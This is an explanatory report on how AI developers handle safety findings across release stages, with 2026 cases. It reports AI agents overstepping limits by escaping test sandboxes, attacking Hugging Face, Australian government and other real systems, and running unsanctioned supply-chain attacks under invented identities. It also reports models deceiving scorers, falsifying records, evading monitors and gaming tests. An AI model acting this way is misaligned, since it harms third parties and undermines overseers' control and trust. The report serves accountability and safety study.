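# Responding to AI Safety Problems Before and After a Model Is Released

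## What changes when an AI model is released?

Companies that build large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually expand access to them in stages. Staff test a new model first. A few chosen partners may get it next, then customers over the internet, and in some cases anyone who wants to download it. A safety problem can be discovered at any stage, and what the company can do about it depends heavily on which stage that is.

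In a hypothetical case, a company tests a model built for office work in a simulated firm with simulated money. The testers instruct the model to draft payments and wait for a manager's approval, but in 3 of 200 runs it sends the payment without waiting. This result is a finding, meaning evidence from testing or research that a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, whether or not anyone has come to harm. An incident occurs outside a sealed test, when a model causes harm, or acts without permission on real systems or people. If the same model sent a real firm's money without approval, that would be an incident, even if the bank returned all the money.

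### What there is to release

A model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes them as values that the model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means adjusting the weights through further training on new examples. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

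Model weights are files that people can copy, but running them is harder. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone can download, needs at least eight high-end processors costing about $200,000, not including the servers. Some smaller models run on a personal computer.

The developer trains the model and decides who gets it. A host either stores the weights for others to download or runs the model on its own servers to answer requests. Many developers host their own models, and cloud companies run models that others have built. Hugging Face, the central site for downloads, held more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Regulators are public bodies that make and enforce rules for developers and hosts. They often lack the means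 to test a model themselves and rely on specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A developer can try to stop the early payments by changing the model or by changing what surrounds it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, makes this distinction between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that monitor and control the model while it runs.

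A developer can create trained-in safeguards by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, rewarding the model for answers that people rate highly, or training it on examples of attacks it is likely to face. In the payment case, the developer might add thousands of exercises in which the model should wait for the manager. These safeguards are stored in the weights, so every copy of the weights includes them.

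Surrounding safeguards are programs and rules separate from the model. One common type is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Others include limits on how much one account can do, logs of past use, and restrictions on what the model can access. For the payment model, the simplest safeguard is a lock in the banking software that stops money from leaving until a manager clicks a button. The lock would work even if the tendency in the model's weights didn't change.

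Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. The company also tested the classifiers against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that make its safeguards fail. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic does not expect to rule out universal jailbreaks, but says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

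That goal depends on someone watching, so only a host can enforce surrounding safeguards. Every request to a hosted model passes through the host's machines, and the user can't opt out of the checks there. A person who runs a downloaded copy chooses which checks to run. A hospital might choose stricter ones than the developer did, and a criminal would choose none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that identity checks on users, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where a model runs all require control of the interface between the user and the model.

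A downloaded copy of a model keeps the safeguards it was trained with, but the holder can train them away. Fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data did this. Hosting a model does not entirely remove the problem, since some hosts let customers fine-tune it on their servers, which can also override its safeguards.

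### One finding at four stages

The table follows the payment model from the developer's own offices to public download.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Who can see how people use it | Who can change it | What no one can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Staff and invited testers | The developer | The developer | Anything the model has done on real systems; a theft of the weights |
| Limited access | Chosen partners, for their own work | The developer, and each partner for its own use | The developer | Answers the partners already hold; actions on their systems |
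| Hosted for the public | Anyone the host accepts as a user | The host, and each customer for its own use | The developer; customers too, where the host offers fine-tuning | Answers and actions across all users, including answers that others have used to train rival models |
| Open-weight | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Only whoever runs each copy | Anyone with a copy | The release itself |

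*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions of internal deployment, some of which cover only the developer's own organisation, while another allows a few outside experts. Internal deployment may last for weeks or be permanent. At this stage, the developer of the payment model can retrain it, test it again or shelve it without customers noticing. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen model weights would carry much the same risks as published ones, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

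Under limited access, a small number of users put the model to real work. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. If twenty firms get the payment model and each asks it for fifty payments a day, about 15 payments a day will go out early, assuming the tendency shows up as often as it did in the test. Those would be repeated real incidents, but the developer knows all twenty firms and can call them.

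Once the model is publicly hosted, a million payments a day at the same rate would include 15,000 early ones. The rate is uncertain because it comes from a simulated firm and may differ in a real one, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. One change on the servers reaches every user. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and its sister models for 30 days to support this kind of work.

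Even so, a model's host sees the requests and answers but often little of what customers do with the answers afterwards. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude.

Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses every item on that list for each downloaded copy. It cannot revoke a copy or see what the copy is doing. A host can take down the download page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but people who already have the file can pass it on. Some developers never rely on a single page. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no one party controls. The developer of the payment model can still publish a corrected version, but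 it will help only those who install it. Other people will have made derivatives (modified versions) and shared them under their own names, so the early-payment problem may turn up in products whose makers never heard of the finding.

Open weights also help with this problem because outside researchers can examine them directly, look for the cause of the early payments and check whether the developer's account of those payments is true. A hosted service allows this only to a limited degree. When more people look, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed. Some copies also remain in view, because large models need expensive hardware and many users rent machines from cloud companies. A company that runs the model for its customers can add its own filters. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, a Chinese model, gives both instructions for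 running the weights on one's own computer and a list of providers that run them.

### The steps in between

Four stages are a simplification. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use, through a chat application and an interface for other companies' software, to the publication of weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use. Availability also differs from practical access. Solaiman and colleagues point out that most university researchers may be unable to use a model that is free to download, while people with no technical skill, including some who mean harm, can use a hosted model through a simple chat window.

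Developers also move along the scale at very different speeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss could be downloaded the day they were announced. In July 2026, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted model for eleven days before releasing the weights.

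Releasing a model in steps lets its developer watch for unexpected uses and adjust safeguards while it still has control, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Z.ai recently took this approach with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because it found that the model had become better at exploiting security flaws than it expected. The model scored 54.4 on one test of that skill, against 24.4 for the previous version, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on the release. Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then widened hosted access and released the weights publicly on 28 August.

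Tse and colleagues present this sequence as an example for others to follow, though Z.ai staff contributed to the framework. Two weeks is also short for the purpose. According to earlier research that NTIA quotes, serious study of how a system affects society takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

A developer can also release the same weights at two levels of access at once. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one underlying model. Anthropic opened Fable to everyone with its classifiers in place, and offered Mythos, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of partners. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the current versions keep this arrangement and that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for Mythos. A weakness in the classifiers surrounding Fable is a problem for Fable, but a tendency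 trained into the weights, such as making payments without approval, would affect both products. Anthropic expected the two to show similar levels of misaligned behaviour for this reason.

### Taking a model back

Withdrawing a model means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting copies already supplied returned, disabled or taken out of use. (EU law has its own definitions of both terms.) The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because users hold no copies, and supply and use end together when the host switches it off. With an open-weight model such as the payment model, the developer can withdraw it by deleting the files from its download page, but a recall would need the cooperation of everyone who has a copy, and the developer does not know who they are. Tse and colleagues accept that such a release cannot be reversed, so their scheme looks to the wider ecosystem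 for a response if a developer discovers after publication that a model was too dangerous to release.

The evidence about the payment model, 3 runs in 200, has stayed the same throughout. Before release, the developer could act on it by delaying the launch. After a hosted launch, acting on it may mean cutting off firms that have come to depend on the model, and once the weights are published, the strongest measures may no longer work. Should evidence that would have justified holding a model back also justify withdrawing it, or does release change what a developer, a host or a regulator ought to do with the same finding?

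## What happens when the problem is found before release?

Before release, the developer has the only copies of a model, and few or no customers depend on it. The developer can retrain the model, add safeguards around it, restrict who gets it, delay the launch or cancel it, and can take several of these steps at once.

Retraining targets the tendency itself, but the model may learn to wait for the manager only in situations that resemble its training exercises. Adding a safeguard such as the lock in the banking software leaves the tendency in place for the next product built on the same weights. Restricting access reduces the number of payments at risk. The value of a delay depends on what the developer does with the time. Cancelling the launch protects customers, but the developer may still use the model internally or build the next version from it.

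### Written conditions for holding a model back

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that sets the precautions a model needs based on the risks it presents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to be rated "Critical" in cybersecurity under the framework. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

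OpenAI may release a model rated Critical once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The rating requires stronger safeguards both during development and before launch. These must address criminals who try to use the model for attacks, as well as unauthorised actions by the model itself. The standard for release has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

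The framework also covers use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes alignment tests, which measure how reliably a model acts as its developer intends. An Astra model must pass them before staff can use it widely as a coding assistant. After passing, the model goes through a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's precautions in the same order, from sealed test environments during research, to alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, to protections against misuse and misbehaviour once the public has access.

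On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. Unlike OpenAI's rule, which depends on what a model can do, this pause depends on how well the filters work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

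### Restrictions and delays in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Those organisations used the model to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. The size of the leap is less clear. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was uncertain.

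About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with classifiers around it. The restriction had delayed public access while defenders had the model, but it applied only to Anthropic. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber ability, while Mythos was still unavailable to the public.

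In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, while it isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. Soon afterwards it judged that Astra might reach the Critical level, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several more weeks. It restarted one large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

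On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model at the Critical level that OpenAI had planned to release.

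OpenAI delayed the release until 3 September. In the meantime, it trained the model to refuse more often. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It warned customers that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

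Anthropic's delay of November 2026 came much earlier in a model's life. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate does not cover whether the extra work will make Anthropic's next model safer.

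### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the release had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them.

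According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. That makes the two failings more serious, because the longer a model works alone, the more its user relies on it to stay within the task and report truthfully what it did.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an opinion article for Transformer, Jackson (2026) notes that the decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, since it came the day before DevDay, the company's event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but doubted that publicity was the only motive, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

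OpenAI cancelled the product but will keep using its base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the failings, so the cancellation was partly a decision to retrain. Fortune reported that the company has deactivated another unreleased model, which played a key part in the Hugging Face attack.

According to Jackson, GPT-6.1 did poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. OpenAI published no test scores for the model, so outsiders don't know how large the difference was.

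### AISI's test of the released model

Also on 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. The study was about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own products, so the damage spreads to everyone who uses it.

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes tests that AISI ran on Astra before the model's public release. In several recent incidents, AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity test had attacked real targets outside it, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do the same.

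The researchers gave the model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every command it typed and every website it visited, so it could not reach any real system or person. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block unauthorised attacks, to see what the model would attempt when nothing stopped it.

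GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. In a typical run, GPT-6 Astra picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and submitted the code under invented identities (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In some runs it also argued against security reviews that had correctly spotted the problem.

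The model often asked for permission first, but the only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that message as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that no human had written it. This is a weakness in the test's design as well as in the model, because a person might well have said no, and the test can't show how often the model would then have stopped. But many companies run agents overnight with nobody there to reply, and those agents would also get an automated message.

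AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not on the list of targets was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). The drop is too large to put down to chance, although the second rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. Much of the behaviour evidently depended on the unclear boundary, but some of it persisted after AISI clarified the instructions.

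The main doubt about the study is whether the model attacked because it had noticed that it was in a simulation. It often raised that possibility in its reasoning, and AISI accepts that this may partly explain its behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it correctly took the targets to be fake, the study would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. In a post that Jackson quotes, Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing team, replied that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real". The system card adds that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real incidents. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack a real one by mistake.

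The 29.2% figure measures the model's own tendency to overstep, without safeguards, in scenarios AISI chose to tempt it. Customers use Astra with its classifiers on and in other situations, so the figure doesn't describe what they would see. The study didn't measure how much of the overstepping the safeguards would catch.

### What OpenAI had disclosed at launch

OpenAI already knew about the tendency. Its system card of 3 September, published 25 days before AISI's study, includes a section on the institute's tests, which reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The model tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases and sometimes (27%) proceeded after receiving only automated messages.

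AISI's later figures are higher. The gap between 12% and 29.2% could come from a different mix of scenarios or a different definition of an attack, so it doesn't show that the model got worse during September.

This appeared deep in a long document. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published the same day, described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and did not mention AISI's result. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that in one of its own tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

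OpenAI had evidence for its claim. The table sets results from the system card beside AISI's.

| What the test counted | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get past a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
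| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, with rules on when to ask first | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Complete supply-chain attacks on outside projects | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first and last rows seem to contradict each other, because both tests gave a model a very hard hacking problem and an illegitimate way around it. In OpenAI's test, this was a service that the testers had planted next to the task. In AISI's, it was other people's software, reached over the internet. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and the effects of that training may have carried over to its own test but only partly to AISI's. OpenAI cautions that two planted services give limited evidence about other tasks.

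Some outside results favoured Astra. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had both models label data in a simulated research project, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Test awareness may also have affected the results of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, where it appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases and in Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

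The system card also describes weaknesses in monitoring, one of the main safeguards OpenAI had added. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI responds that the model's own alignment has to be the main protection, with monitoring as a second layer. This makes the conflict between OpenAI's alignment tests and AISI's more important.

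### What happened to GPT-6 Astra afterwards

GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market after AISI, a government institute, published its study of how the model behaves when it works without supervision. The system card's change log lists no correction to the model after the study. On 9 September, before the study came out, OpenAI had already added a warning that an absence of failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The next entry after the study is from 29 September, one day after its publication, and announces "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

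The change log records edits to a document, and OpenAI can adjust a classifier or a monitor without adding an entry, so the log is weak evidence that the company did nothing. OpenAI may also have had little reason to add safeguards after the study of 28 September. It had AISI's earlier results before launch, and it launched the model with classifiers and monitoring designed to stop unauthorised attacks, so its response to the finding may already have been in place on 3 September.

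### Was there a double standard?

The two announcements of 28 September look inconsistent. OpenAI cancelled one model because it exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions, but kept selling GPT-6, which in AISI's simulations had also exceeded its instructions, by inventing people and attacking strangers' software. If the only difference was that customers already had GPT-6, OpenAI was holding a released model to a lower standard.

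The difference between OpenAI's two decisions can't be explained by GPT-6 already being on the market, because both decisions were about unreleased models. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI had results from those tests when it decided to launch. OpenAI went ahead in early September after looking at a mixed set of results, and stopped in late September after looking at another set.

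The rule that a new model must be better aligned than the last could have produced both outcomes. OpenAI compared each model with earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra would pass because it did better than Sol on most of the company's tests, while GPT-6.1 would fail because it did worse than earlier models on deception and on staying within its task. Cancelling GPT-6.1 also left customers with the model OpenAI considered better behaved, whereas pulling GPT-6 would have sent many of them back to Sol, which did worse on five of the six measures in the table.

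That rule has two problems. First, its outcome depends on which tests count. On AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to carry out a complete attack, and a company that gave this result the most weight would have held the model back. OpenAI gave more weight to its own, broader set of tests. That choice was defensible, but OpenAI had the most to gain from a launch, and it left the unfavourable result out of its summary. Second, a comparison with the previous model sets no fixed limit. A new model could improve a great deal and still get past barriers often. On one test, Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

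The evidence for and against a double standard is therefore weak, because nobody has published results for both models on the same test. AISI did not test GPT-6.1. If OpenAI released GPT-6.1's scores on the tests in the table, outsiders could see whether it was much worse than GPT-6 or only slightly worse. If it was only slightly worse, the standard had probably risen during September, and it would be reasonable to ask whether GPT-6 could still meet it.

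AISI may not always be able to fill such gaps. Three days before the cancellation, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Jackson argues that no private company should decide alone whether a model is safe enough to release, since a rival may take advantage of its restraint. He wants governments to have the power to assess models first. The cancellation supports only part of this argument, because the company did stop a launch at some disadvantage to itself, although the public had to take its word for why.

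AISI did get access to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports tests of whether both models, with their cyber safeguards off, could break into a well-protected simulated company network. These tests measured ability, so they don't settle whether the newer model is any less likely to attack outsiders without being asked.

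## Can a model cause an incident before it is released?

An unreleased model may still be able to reach the public's systems, depending on what its developer connects it to. Developers test many models as agents, meaning copies that work through a task by themselves with software tools, and some of those tools give them internet access. In tests of hacking ability, developers often also switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the most a model can do. In the summer of 2026, agents in tests and in training attacked real organisations several times.

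### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got past both restrictions and looked for anything that would help them pass the exercises.

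An internal research model, which only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release, did most of the damage. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, although the copies in the test ran without the classifiers that customers' copies have. Agents running on Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to the technical report it published in August. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service, and the security team discovered that the agents had taken control of it. The team took the service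 offline, closed the gaps it knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents were communicating. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, contained it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its research systems, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

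OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the internal model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It kept Sol on sale. OpenAI had the only copies of the internal model, yet it needed more than a week to account for all of them.

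OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a reason for treating the product differently from the test copies. After the breach, the company built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also concluded that its reasoning monitors, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from OpenAI's own work after the event, and the second assumes the monitors as they were in August, after the company had studied what went wrong.

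The company also now requires staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The staff on call understood where the activity came from but not how serious it was.

### What METR's investigation found

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

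Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, had given a different motive, saying that the models were trying to get test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). It also called the internal model a "pre-release model", but OpenAI clarified a week later that this model was a research prototype never meant for release. The early statement was still useful because other companies learned what such agents could do before the investigation was finished.

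Wijk and colleagues also found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but investigators rely on the same records, so a developer that reviews old transcripts for incidents can't assume they are complete.

The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they marked. They also used AI agents to read much of the material, and these were often unreliable. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so their report is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but not of how well the company responded.

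### The delay in telling Australia

After the breach, OpenAI searched its older records for similar behaviour and found that one of its agents had entered Australian government systems in June. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four government systems.

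According to documents released by the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email the following afternoon. The government was slow too, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

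On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice to Australian organisations about the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI agent had entered Australian government systems five weeks earlier, but the agency did not learn of this until 15 September.

OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It could have done so, since in the July breach it published early findings a day after making the connection and corrected them later. However, Hugging Face had already announced that attack, whereas no one in Australia knew there had been an incident.

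Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and criticised the delay. His government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

OpenAI was also slow to publicise an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki site and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. The company considered this similar to behaviour it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The lack of a standard may explain why a company hesitates over what to publish, but it is a weaker reason for not telling a system's owner that an agent has entered it.

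### OpenAI's second training pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot run by someone else. This time the monitoring worked, raising an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. 吴 (2026) reported for Chinese state television, in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, that OpenAI ended the training run after two and a half hours. That is much longer than the 30 minutes in the new rule for severe alerts, but OpenAI judged the incident less serious than its earlier ones, so the rule may not have applied.

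On 25 September, OpenAI published an account of the incident and paused the training and testing of its latest models, along with internal work in which those models used tools. The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Instead of resuming the run in which the agent had broken the rules, OpenAI decided to start training over, with more work on alignment.

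Hours before OpenAI paused training of its latest models, it disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents overstepped their instructions on US government websites. In one case, described in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In another, agents found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. OpenAI warned the agencies. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

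This response was broader than the incident of 20 September alone seems to justify, because an agent that consults a chatbot has done far less harm than one that breaks into a company. But staff had treated the warnings before the July breach as minor, so by September OpenAI had reason to act on even a small warning.

### Released models in internal tests

Other incidents involved models that were already available in some form. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

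AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available to selected partners, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI later looked for this behaviour in simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra.

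Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and a single agent was responsible for much of the activity. The counts are therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they look. AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explains the overstepping, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

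AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute ended every run within an hour. It worked with GitHub, where most of the activity took place, to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted. AISI published its findings on 4 August, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It then tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

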